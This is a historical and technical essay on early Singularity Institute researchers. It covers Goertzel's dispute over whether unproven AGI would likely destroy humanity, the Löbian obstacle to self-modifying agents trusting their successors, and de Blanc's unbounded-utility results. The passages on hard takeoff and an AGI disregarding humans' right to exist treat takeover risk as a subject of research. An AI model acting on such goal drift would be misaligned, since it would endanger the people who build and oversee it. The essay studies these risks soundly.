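# Early researchers of the Singularity Institute: Goertzel, Herreshoff, de Blanc, Hay, Rayhawk and the visiting fellows

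## The Institute in the 2000s and Goertzel as Director of Research

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American nonprofit that set out to make advanced AI safe. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it on 27 July 2000. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its present name, in January 2013. Yudkowsky was its best-known thinker throughout. Between the mid-2000s and 2011, a small, changing group did research alongside him: Marcello Herreshoff, Peter de Blanc, Nick Hay, Steve Rayhawk, several visiting fellows, and Ben Goertzel, who held the title of Director of Research.

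At first the Institute meant to build an AI itself. In an April 2001 notice on the website of the Foresight Institute (2001), a nanotechnology think-tank, Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity", the point at which machines smarter than people begin to design even smarter machines. It planned to do this by building a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite itself. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans even as it improves itself.

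In the Institute's theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. Its utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. For example, an action with a 10% chance of an outcome worth 50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5. A self-modifying AI can rewrite its own program or build its successor, and the new version might have a different goal. Institute staff told an interviewer in 2011 that one of their main questions was how to build a system that keeps changing its own code while its overall goal stays constant (interview notes, Open Philanthropy, 2011).

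Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004. Under Emerson, the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor and started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Emerson left in early 2009, and Michael Vassar took over as president that February.

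The mission on the Institute's tax returns changed twice in these years. Until 2006 it was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 the Institute added the aim of fostering a research community for both safe and Friendly AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the whole range of problems humans can. In 2010 it narrowed this to a community focused on "safe Artificial General Intelligence", and replaced its promise to develop AGI with a promise of "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI. The 2007 wording could accommodate someone who mainly wanted to get AGI built, as Goertzel did. His time as Director of Research falls almost exactly between the two changes.

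### Goertzel's title and OpenCog

Goertzel's curriculum vitae (2021) lists a doctorate in mathematics, four years as chief technology officer of Webmind, a New York company where he managed more than 80 scientists and engineers, and ten years as head of his next AI company, Novamente. He and Yudkowsky had known each other since the late 1990s. Goertzel recalls in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety, and that on the same visit Yudkowsky showed him a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself.

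The date of the appointment is uncertain. Timelines gives 2007, while LessWrong's *Ben Goertzel*, a short biography on the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, gives 2008. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, wrote that he took the title when the Institute was helping to fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, which also suggests 2008. His 2025 recollection, "the early aughts", is too early to fit this account. The best evidence from the time is UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a biography on a university research group's site, which already gives him the title. It was written between the AGI conferences of March 2008 and March 2009.

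The date when Goertzel stopped being Director of Research is clearer. Timelines puts it in 2010, and by 29 October of that year he was writing about the post in the past tense. The Institute's page of advisers still listed him as Director of Research until a LessWrong reader noticed and the Institute corrected it. Goertzel's curriculum vitae does not mention the post.

OpenCog was an attempt to reach AGI by combining several AI methods, including reasoning with uncertain facts and the evolution of small programs, around a shared store of knowledge. Novamente donated the code and designs that its programmers had produced between 2001 and 2007, and the Institute gave a grant. *The Open Cognition Project*, the project's own page, lists the Institute's funding under January 2008 and eleven students working on free software for OpenCog that summer under June 2008. Later accounts call the students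 "interns", but they were paid through Google Summer of Code, a Google programme that funds student work on open-source projects, so they probably should not be counted as Institute researchers. About thirty people attended a developers' meeting that October, and the project credited the turnout partly to interest from the Singularity Summit.

Goertzel wrote that he "never actually directed any research there apart from OpenCog". Others directed the rest, which in those years included unpublished theory work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Occasional talk of working in a more unified way led to nothing. Goertzel thought all this was normal for a small start-up.

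According to Goertzel, his tie to the Institute weakened when Emerson handed the leadership to Vassar. The Institute decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up his title, which no longer described his work. He did not give Vassar's reasons. His explanation for why the Institute's researchers were doing no practical AGI work in 2010 was that anyone who fully believes an AGI without a safety proof will probably kill everyone should not be building one. An organisation whose researchers believed this could hardly keep paying for OpenCog. The Institute's new mission statement that year is consistent with this explanation, though the link is inferred from the timing. From 2010 to 2012, OpenCog was funded by a Hong Kong technology grant, which paid seven programmers to use it to control video-game characters.

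### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel published his essay on 29 October 2010, after an earlier post about his AGI project had drawn many hostile comments. People influenced by the Institute told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so it would not kill everybody. One of them, who probably had no direct link to the Institute, compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust.

What he called the Scary Idea is the claim that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", is highly likely to bring an involuntary end to the human race. He accepted a weaker claim, that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, and thought the same of nanotechnology and biotechnology. His quarrel was with "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for it, so he put one together from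 what he had read and heard around the Institute:

1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to drift rapidly into something with little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it improves itself again and again and gains intelligence too fast for people to stop it.
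4. A hard takeoff from a design that is not provably Friendly will very probably lead to a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel granted that the argument makes sense if one accepts the premises. But the premises must also be very probable. If a takeoff has a probability of one half, and a bad result following it also has a probability of one half, the combined probability is one quarter, which is alarming but well short of "highly likely".

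By the next day LessWrong had a thread on the essay, *Ben Goertzel* (2010). Most of those who answered him seem to have been readers of the site rather than Institute staff, so the thread is better evidence of how people defended the Institute's case than of any official position. Some were puzzled that he had needed to reconstruct the argument, since his version matched what they had been reading for years. One pointed to a two-page conference paper. Another concluded that if nobody could answer him with a link to a single well-structured statement, the Institute ought to write one.

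Goertzel found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible, but thought that enough intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness that works against "squashing other sentiences". He was no surer of this than of its opposite. A commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread replied that the space of possible minds "contains every combination of intelligence and empathy". This claim is only about which minds can exist, and another reader pointed out that the strange ones may still have very little weight in that space.

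One commenter then argued that self-interest would lead a very intelligent AGI to keep humans around, because it would gain more from a long run of mutually useful dealings than from quickly destroying them. The law of comparative advantage seems to support this, since trade can benefit even a party that is better at everything. But the law assumes that neither side can convert the other into something more productive. An AGI able to rearrange human atoms into an extension of itself might well gain more from conversion than from trade, so self-interest alone is poor protection for humans. The thread did not settle how likely builders are to produce an AGI with no other motive.

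Goertzel doubted that human value is particularly fragile, arguing that it has changed through history, already takes many forms and will go on changing together with AGI. A commenter replied that the hard part is getting roughly human values into a machine in the first place, that drift was never the main worry, and that most AGI programmers underestimate how complex those values are. Goertzel comes close to conceding this later in the essay, where he calls human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and says that people grasp it mainly through practice and empathy. The variety of human cultures is weak evidence about machines, since people in all of those cultures have the same kind of brain.

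Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible, but he did not know how to estimate the odds. He thought it very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress to that level, which would leave time to observe and learn. One of the replies concerned competition. Suppose an AI designs a successor, checks that the successor has the same values, hands over control, and the process repeats. Checking takes time, so if the builders have published the code, or somebody has stolen it, a group that checks less will move faster. Gradual progress does not remove that pressure.

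Goertzel had no strong sense of the probable outcome if an AGI that seemed friendly, but had not been proven so, underwent a takeoff. He expected it to depend on features of the system that researchers would identify over years and decades of work with early AGIs. His critics drew an analogy with ordinary programming. Complex software nearly always has faults in its untested parts, and a self-improving AGI would need to have none, from its first run, in the part that keeps it from killing people. The machine could repair its own faults only if it and its builders agreed on what counts as a fault. The analogy is persuasive that there would be errors, but the claims that they would be fatal and that the first run would be the one that matters again depend on a sudden takeoff, which Goertzel disputed.

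He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. A proof about computation applies to mathematical computers, but real computers follow physical laws that scientists sometimes revise. Such a proof also needs an exact goal, and nobody knows how to turn the everyday notion of safety into one. Yudkowsky proposed getting human values into an AI through Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. Goertzel considered this great science fiction and incredibly infeasible. He had sketched his own design, GOLEM, which he thought was closer to provable Friendliness than anything the Institute had made public, but it would need far more computing power than anybody could provide. He strongly suspected that high general intelligence on realistic hardware requires some fundamental unpredictability.

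One of the Institute's defenders conceded that nobody had managed a formal proof for anything close to that complexity, and that the proof would be as likely to contain bugs as the program. But the commenter argued that there were many options between making an AI and hoping it worked out, and waiting for a complete proof. AI researchers at the time seemed to publish everything and take no safety precautions, and the commenter thought they could become more cautious without such a proof.

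Goertzel's alternative was to build early AGIs (artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, game characters, robot butlers), study their ethics as well as their cognition, and use the results to work towards a theory. Humanity could then decide what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing development, or setting up an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology. He acknowledged that, for anyone who believes the Scary Idea, the experiment could itself cause the disaster, because the toddlers might rapidly become far more intelligent. He worried much more about "nasty humans" who would use early AGIs for destruction or hurriedly build a superhuman one. At least one reader had always considered this risk part of the Scary Idea.

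How fast AI improves, whether intelligence tends to bring empathy, and how often a plausible design goes wrong are empirical questions, and early AGIs could provide some of the evidence. There was a separate disagreement about what to do before that evidence was available. Goertzel put the burden of proof on those who wanted AGI projects to stop. He wrote that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely, and that delay also does harm, because people die every day of diseases that AGI might help to cure. He suggested, half joking, that anyone who held back on speculative grounds was "killing my grandma".

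The other side argued from expected utility that even a modest probability of losing the whole human future outweighs a great deal. Sceptics in the thread objected that such arithmetic would justify acting on any far-fetched catastrophe. The reply was that the objection applies to vanishingly small probabilities, not to 1%, since things with a 1% chance happen fairly often. Another commenter argued that more thought about friendliness makes a developer's AGI more likely to be friendly but less likely to be the first. Nobody had a good estimate of either effect. This commenter concluded that more people should work on Friendly AI, not that fewer should work on AGI, a position Goertzel could have accepted.

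He was still an adviser to the Institute when he wrote the essay, in which he praised its conferences. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) resumed the argument publicly in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, began with points they agreed on, including that humanity is on a risky course in general.

### Goertzel in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a later head of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a reply on 1 October that year, Goertzel argued that they go from being unable to rule out extinction to treating it as nearly certain. He said he had made largely the same point in his 2010 essay.

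In his 2025 reply, Goertzel gave a sharper answer on random minds. He argued that nobody will draw a mind at random, because people will make "mind children" that start with some version of human values and are meant to serve at least some humans. He also argued that intelligence and values go together in practice, since mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that training already influences how language models behave. The point about random minds is good, but the one about mammals is weaker. As a commenter had noted in 2010, evolution may have produced both intelligence and empathy in animals, and nobody is building AI by natural selection. A reader of the 2025 reply added that Goertzel had overstated his target, because the book's warning is about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current technologies". Goertzel himself does not think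 scaled-up language models will become AGI, and his own system, Hyperon, has a different design.

In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 podcast debate with Shapira, Goertzel said he expects human-level AGI around 2029, give or take a few years, and a massive increase in capability within six to twelve months after it. He now holds something near the takeoff premise that he would not put odds on in 2010, but he still rejects the conclusion. Asked for his probability of doom, he avoided the question by answering π per cent. He would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could, because he believes that his own group can reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government. That September, after the chief executive of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI had both suggested that AGI was already here, the AGI Society, a scholarly society that Goertzel leads,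 published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with tests that researchers have proposed.

The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. Goertzel told Shapira that it is probably true in principle but "very dishonest and misleading" as a guide to what people will build. But he had tried and failed to convince himself mathematically that a superintelligence that starts out nasty would probably become compassionate.

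Goertzel had meanwhile spent much of the previous year on the Institute's old question of whether an AI's goals stay stable while it modifies itself. He is satisfied that a system well above human level will probably stay compassionate if it starts out that way and has the right architecture, since it has the resources to simulate a change to its code before making it. He found no such result for a system barely at human level, and he thinks MIRI's researchers met the same limit, that the theory works best near infinite computing power. For smaller systems, he is doing what he proposed in 2010. His team's experimental agent OmegaClaw can rewrite its own code during a conversation and has occasionally broken itself by doing so, so the team changed it to try modifications on a copy first. He worries most about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people will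 be fighting over who controls the machines. That period begins with systems barely at human level, for which he has no proof that goals stay stable.

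## Herreshoff's work with Yudkowsky on self-modifying AI

The theory work that Goertzel did not direct was also about whether an AI's goals stay stable while it rewrites itself. Marcello Herreshoff had competed nationally in mathematics and computing olympiads when Yudkowsky met him. In *Say Not “Complexity”*, part of his online essay series on reasoning called the Sequences, Yudkowsky recounts asking Herreshoff how an AI might work out for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube. Instead of being programmed with a solution, which is trivial, the AI would have to discover the laws of the cube and invent the idea of a "macro", a reusable sequence of moves. Herreshoff suggested that the AI would need "complexity" for the various steps. Yudkowsky objected that the word does not make any one mechanism more likely than another. Herreshoff saw that "emergence" has the same fault, and said he would now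 have to think about how it might actually happen. Yudkowsky decided that Herreshoff might be teachable, later took him on as an "apprentice", and worked with him for a year on AI theory.

The two often ran into steps they did not understand, and agreed to call them "magic", as in "X magically does Y". The word reminded them that they had a gap to fill later, whereas a word like "complexity" would have looked like an answer. Yudkowsky suspected that academics are under pressure to hide such gaps, since a journal may reject a paper if they admit one in it. He thought the pressure was worse for founders of AI start-ups, who would have to admit they do not know how to build an AI.

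The essay does not date the year of joint work, which probably fell between January 2005 and April 2009. At that early meeting, Herreshoff had already read an essay of Yudkowsky's that Timelines dates to January 2005, and Yudkowsky finished the Sequences in April 2009. It is uncertain what formal post Herreshoff held, if any.

Little of the work was public at the time, and in 2010 a LessWrong reader had to ask who Herreshoff was. Another commenter, who had spent a weekend at the Institute's house, thought the pair had worked partly on a mathematical version of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for giving an AI human values. This commenter had seen none of the work and warned that the memory might be wrong. The commenter also divided Friendly AI into two problems, defining what the AI should do and proving that it will keep that goal when it changes itself. The paper that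 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff eventually released is about the second problem.

### The problem of trusting a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* came out as an early draft in 2013. Yudkowsky credited the research to Herreshoff and himself, without specifying who did which part. They refined it at a week-long workshop in November 2012 with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, and again at a three-week workshop in April 2013.

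The paper treats self-modification as a special case of building another agent. Someone who wants a road to a city could attach stronger arms to lift the paving stones. Attaching them amounts to building a new creature with the same goal and stronger arms, and letting it take over. An agent "tiles" if it will approve building a successor very similar to itself, with the same goal, so that the pattern repeats. Forbidding an AI from rewriting its own code would not remove the problem, because it could still write a new AI.

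One reader of the draft doubted that a series of very similar agents was a good model, since an AI seemed more likely to build a very different successor in a single step. Another replied that some changes will probably be large, but that no change should force an AI to alter its goals or the mathematics it relies on. Small improvements may also be worth making, and a theory of self-modification should not need a special case for them.

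Let A1 be an agent with goal G that reasons in a mathematical theory T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof. An action is "safe" if it either achieves G or changes nothing that matters. A1 takes an action only after proving in T that it is safe. A1 is considering whether to build A0, an agent with the same goal, theory and rule for acting.

1. A1 examines A0's design and proves that A0 will act only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
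2. Before it can build A0, A1 must prove that A0's actions will be safe.
3. A1 therefore has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe".

A1 could avoid the third step by predicting and checking every action A0 will take. But then A0 would hardly be smarter than A1, and there would be little point in building it. The paper's "Vingean principle" is that an agent should be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. The agent can prove general facts about the successor, such as that its motors move only after it has found a valid proof.

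The third step would be easy if T had a soundness schema, that is, the statement "if T proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can have such a schema, even one that A1 already relies on for everything it does.

### Löb's theorem and the loss of trust

Löb's theorem applies to theories at least as strong as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. By this theorem, if such a theory T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ", then T proves φ. A consistent theory can therefore prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only for sentences φ that it can already prove.

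The proof uses a sentence L about its own provability. Logicians can construct L so that T proves it is equivalent to □L → φ, which means "if T proves L, then φ".

1. By the construction of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves □(L → (□L → φ)).
3. Provability carries over from premises to conclusions, so T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
4. T proves □L → □□L, because a proof of L can itself be checked in T.
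5. Combining steps 3 and 4, T proves □L → □φ.
6. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. With step 5, this gives □L → φ.
7. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L. It therefore proves □L as well, and by step 6 it proves φ.

Since φ can be any sentence, a theory with the full soundness schema would prove everything, including 0 = 1. An agent using it could prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones. The Löbian obstacle is that without the schema, A1 cannot approve A0, even though A0 reasons exactly as A1 does.

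One remedy is to give the first agent a stronger theory than its successor. PA+1 is PA plus axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true. PA+2 adds the same statement about PA+1, and so on. An agent using PA+3 can approve a successor that uses PA+2. That successor can build one that uses PA+1, which can build one that uses PA. The agent using PA cannot approve another PA agent, so the line ends after three successors.

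Starting with PA+1000 only delays the point at which the levels run out. Mathematicians can also define infinite levels, but the first successor would have to use a lower level, and any descending sequence of levels stops after finitely many steps.

Each successor would also be weaker at mathematics than the AI that built it, so the changes would not be improvements in the ordinary sense. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching creature that grows new ones, and always wins eventually, whatever the strategy. PA can prove this for each particular height of hydra but not for all heights at once, while PA+1 can prove the general statement.

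### A way round the obstacle

Suppose the test for an action is relaxed so that an action counts as "acceptable" if it is safe, or if T proves that it is acceptable. This test excludes nothing, because the definition guarantees that any action T proves acceptable is acceptable, and by Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is acceptable. A chain of such proofs therefore need not reach one that establishes safety.

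A better idea is to use an infinite series of theories T0, T1, T2 and so on, all containing T. Each has added axioms stating that whatever the next theory proves is true. The first agent uses T0, its successor uses T1, and there is always another theory for the next successor. But this simple version is inconsistent. Raising every subscript in a T0 proof by one turns it into a T1 proof, and T0 can prove this. T0 then proves that whatever it proves is also provable in T1, and is therefore true. This gives T0 a soundness schema for itself, which Löb's theorem forbids.

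Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the series by attaching a condition to each axiom. They used Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a much stronger theory than PA, and the fact that any proof can be coded as a number. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF". The added axioms of the theory Tn now read:

ψ(n) → (if Tn+1 proves φ, then φ)

An agent can check ψ(n) for any particular n by decoding the number. If ZF is consistent, as mathematicians generally assume, the check always succeeds, and each agent can approve the next. But if T is PA, it cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would prove ZF consistent. T0 can therefore no longer prove itself sound, since raising all the subscripts is safe only if ψ(n) holds for every n.

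The proof that T0 is consistent uses a slightly stronger theory, T+, that can express which sentences of T are true. Suppose T0 proved a contradiction. Some line of the proof would be the first false one, and since T's own axioms are true, that line must be one of the added axioms. For such an axiom to be false, ψ(0) must be true and T1 must prove something false. The proof in T1 then has a first false line too, which requires ψ(1) to be true and T2 to prove something false, and so on without end. So if T0 is inconsistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and ZF is consistent. This whole argument can be carried out in T+. If T0 really were inconsistent, T+ could prove that it is, and would therefore prove that ZF is consistent, which T+ is too weak to do. T0 is therefore consistent.

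The repaired series avoids the weakening of PA+3, PA+2 and PA+1, since every agent in the line keeps at least the strength of T. But T0 can still prove that a contradiction would follow if ψ(n) held for every n. It therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, that is, that ZF is inconsistent. An agent using T0 would have a proof that a computer search for a contradiction in ZF will end, so it could start one, planning to pursue its goal afterwards, and wait forever.

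The paper gives another method, parametric polymorphism, which James Payor credits to Benya Fallenstein in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). It uses a single theory that contains a number k but does not specify its value. If k is above zero, whatever the theory proves is true with k − 1 in place of k. If a successor proves an action safe for k steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. Seen from outside the theory, k can be as large as anyone likes, so the line of successors can continue for any number of steps. But it is unclear what k would mean to the agent, or why a rational agent should believe the theory.

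Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote that their technical methods only partly address "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence", and they did not present either method as a design for a real agent's reasoning. They extended the work to environments the agent only partly knows and, very crudely, to probabilities and expected utility, but left open what rule a self-modifying agent should use when it is uncertain. The mathematician Nik Weaver soon built on their paper with a different logic, in which systems can in effect verify their own soundness. This logic does not assume that every statement is either assertible or not.

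### Why study agents that prove things?

Real AI systems do not usually choose actions by proving theorems about them, and Yudkowsky agreed that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it with a chess program that plays perfectly given infinite computing power, which is a long way from Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997. He argued that anyone who cannot describe even the idealized program is confused about chess and has no hope of writing a practical one. Likewise, he argued, people who cannot solve the paper's simple problems must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. He admitted he could not be certain the analogy holds.

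Yudkowsky also chose proof because small risks accumulate when an AI changes its own code repeatedly. If each change carries an independent 1% risk of ruining the AI's goals, the chance that they survive 100 changes is about 37%. Testing each new version on sample problems always leaves some such risk. If the axioms are true, a proof adds no further risk at each step. Goertzel had objected that proofs apply to mathematical computers and not to physical ones. Yudkowsky's answer covered only the early stages of self-modification, which he expected to take place inside a computer chip, a highly predictable environment.

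One critic of the draft asked which promising route to AGI the model was relevant to. The critic pointed out that a researcher who has never met a child can write about child-rearing without helping anyone raise children. Yudkowsky replied that the paper was not meant to do what the critic asked of it. He also thought the critic's doubts applied to AI research generally, since the critic believed the whole field had come no closer to AGI.

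The chess analogy supports working on simplified problems, but it does not show that this simplification is the right one. Perfect chess and practical chess share the same rules and the same kind of search. But today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose goals nobody can determine from their design, so A1's first step would fail. However, Yudkowsky's point about accumulating risk does not depend on proof, and neither does the problem of trusting a successor whose actions one cannot predict. Another reader suggested that the paper should have considered agents with limited computing time, which assign probabilities to mathematical facts they have not worked out and maximise expected utility. Later researchers took up this approach.

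### Tiling without proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents tile. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched the first basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. In their definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance.

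Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by Wei Dai, under which an agent takes whatever action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like a loss, and most decision theories recommend refusing. But before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so an agent that expects to refuse has a reason to rewrite itself as one that pays. An agent using UDT already pays, so it has no reason to make this change.

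One version of UDT chooses a complete policy, a plan for how to respond to every possible observation. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy has the same outward behaviour without it. If outcomes depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole policy at the start and never has to trust a later decision. This version of UDT therefore fails to capture the Vingean principle.

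An earlier version of UDT chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic, but an agent using it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now, even though it would do better to rewrite itself to press green both times. The result for this version must therefore assume that such situations do not arise.

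In the strongest of these results, the agent knows the rule it will use to make later choices, but not what the choices will be. The result holds only under severe restrictions. A self-modification can change only one response to one observation, and cannot trigger another self-modification. The agent's estimate of the value of its best future choice must also be at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew which choice that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

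The proof also requires a probability distribution that refers to itself. The researchers suggest making this rigorous with a 2013 framework for self-referential probabilities by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz. But that framework is not computationally feasible, so the improved result would still be unrealistic. *Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026) is an attempt to relax the requirement on estimating future choices. The error in the final result is no larger than the error in the agent's estimate. For the agent to tile, its errors must shrink towards zero as it learns, for every self-modification available to it.

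Payor kept to proofs and used a smaller problem. A program is offered either chocolate or the code of a possible successor. It should accept the chocolate, but accept a successor only if every later program in the line will also accept chocolate. A program with the obvious design accepts a successor when it can prove that this condition holds. Such a program cannot approve a copy of itself, because it would need to prove that its own future proofs are correct.

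Payor redefined a good program as one that accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good in the same sense. The program accepts exactly those successors it can prove good, so it meets the second condition automatically and can approve a copy of itself. The failed test for "acceptable" actions let everything through, but this definition excludes any program that refuses chocolate.

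The program's approval still guarantees chocolate only if its theory is sound, which people have to judge from outside the theory. Payor called the method brittle and noted that someone had proposed the idea 13 years earlier. His program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, even though finding one seems almost as good as finding the proof of goodness itself. He suspects that anything achievable with probabilities can also be achieved in logic, and he asks why anyone should trust an agent's probabilities about safety to be sensible.

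Demski had no funding for this work when he asked for help with it in *Seeking Collaborators*. One reader replied that the Löbian obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but that it makes the research considerably harder. The reader preferred to assume that the AI's learning algorithm stays fixed, because a system trained by that algorithm might still become very powerful, and its goals might be easier to reason about.

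## De Blanc's papers on unbounded utility and changing world models

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether an agent can pass its goal on to a successor. Peter de Blanc studied two ways the goal can fail before any successor exists. The agent's expected utilities may be undefined, so that it cannot compare its options, or the agent may abandon the model of the world that its programmers used to define the goal. His 2007 and 2009 papers on the first problem list only Temple University's mathematics department as his affiliation, and it is unclear whether he had any post at the Institute at the time. The Institute's name appears on his 2011 paper on the second problem.

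### Unbounded utility

An agent that has to learn about its environment needs a prior, the probabilities it gives to its hypotheses before it has seen anything. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate. In the usual weighting, which *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes, a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 1/2^ℓ. AIXI drops the programs that don't match what it has seen and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. Nobody could run AIXI, because it is not computable, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how theorists use it as the upper limit in a formal definition of intelligence.

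De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered a simple environment that takes a whole number as input and returns another. The agent has tried a finite number of inputs. It assigns a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results, and a utility to each possible output. The expected utility of an untried input k is the sum, over every such function f, of the probability of f times the utility of f(k). De Blanc proved that this sum does not converge if the utility function is computable and unbounded, whereas it always converges if the utility function is bounded.

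The reason is that a short program can promise an enormous utility. It takes only a few more symbols to write 10^(10^100) than 10^100, so the weight of the hypothesis falls by a modest factor while the utility grows beyond comparison. De Blanc's proof covers every prior whose probabilities have a positive, computable lower bound:

1. List all programs, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs returns for the input k, leaving out programs that never finish. B resembles the Busy Beaver numbers, a famous sequence that outgrows every computable function.
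2. No computable function stays above B from some point on. If one did, adding a constant to it would give a computable function F that is above B everywhere. Somebody could then write a program that finds its own position m in the list and returns F(m). But B(m) would have to be at least as large as F(m), which is a contradiction.
3. For each n, take the program that returns B(n) and turn it into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis agrees with all the agent's data so far, and for any new input it returns the first outcome whose utility is at least B(n) in size.
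4. The probability of this hypothesis can shrink only as fast as some computable function allows. By step 2, B(n) outgrows that function infinitely often.
5. Whenever this happens, the probability times the utility is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to an agent that alternates forever between acting and perceiving, and whose utility depends on its whole sequence of perceptions. If such a utility function is computable and has no upper bound, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower bound either, every expected utility is undefined. The hypotheses that cause the problem in this proof describe environments that do not respond to the agent's actions, so they affect all policies alike. Experience does not rule them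 out, because each one fits everything the agent has perceived.

With unbounded utility, far-fetched hypotheses leave the expected utility calculation without an answer, which is a worse problem than the sceptics in the LessWrong thread on Goertzel's essay suggested.

De Blanc named four ways out in 2009, all of which have a cost:

- **Let utility depend on something other than perceptions.** The theorem then no longer applies, but each new kind of utility function needs its own analysis. De Blanc thought his argument might extend to some of them.
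- **Use an uncomputable utility function.** Suppose the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility is unbounded, yet its expected value is finite. But no program could work out how well the agent is doing.
- **Consider fewer environments.** An agent that gives a computable environment zero probability can never learn that it lives there.
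- **Use a bounded utility function.** De Blanc called this perhaps the simplest approach, and it guarantees convergence. But an agent that values saving lives must then care less and less about additional lives once the number is large enough.

The standard form of AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalise in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, already takes the last of these. Its rewards come from a finite set and count for less the later they arrive, so their total is bounded. Paul Christiano later argued, in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, that the problem is not limited to AIXI's kind of prior, and that anyone with unbounded utilities probably has to stop representing uncertainty by probabilities.

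De Blanc thought the most questionable assumption in his 2009 paper was that utility depends on perceptions. He compared it to assuming that people care about their perception of their family and friends, and not about the family and friends themselves. His next paper was about goals that refer to the world.

### A goal in an outdated ontology

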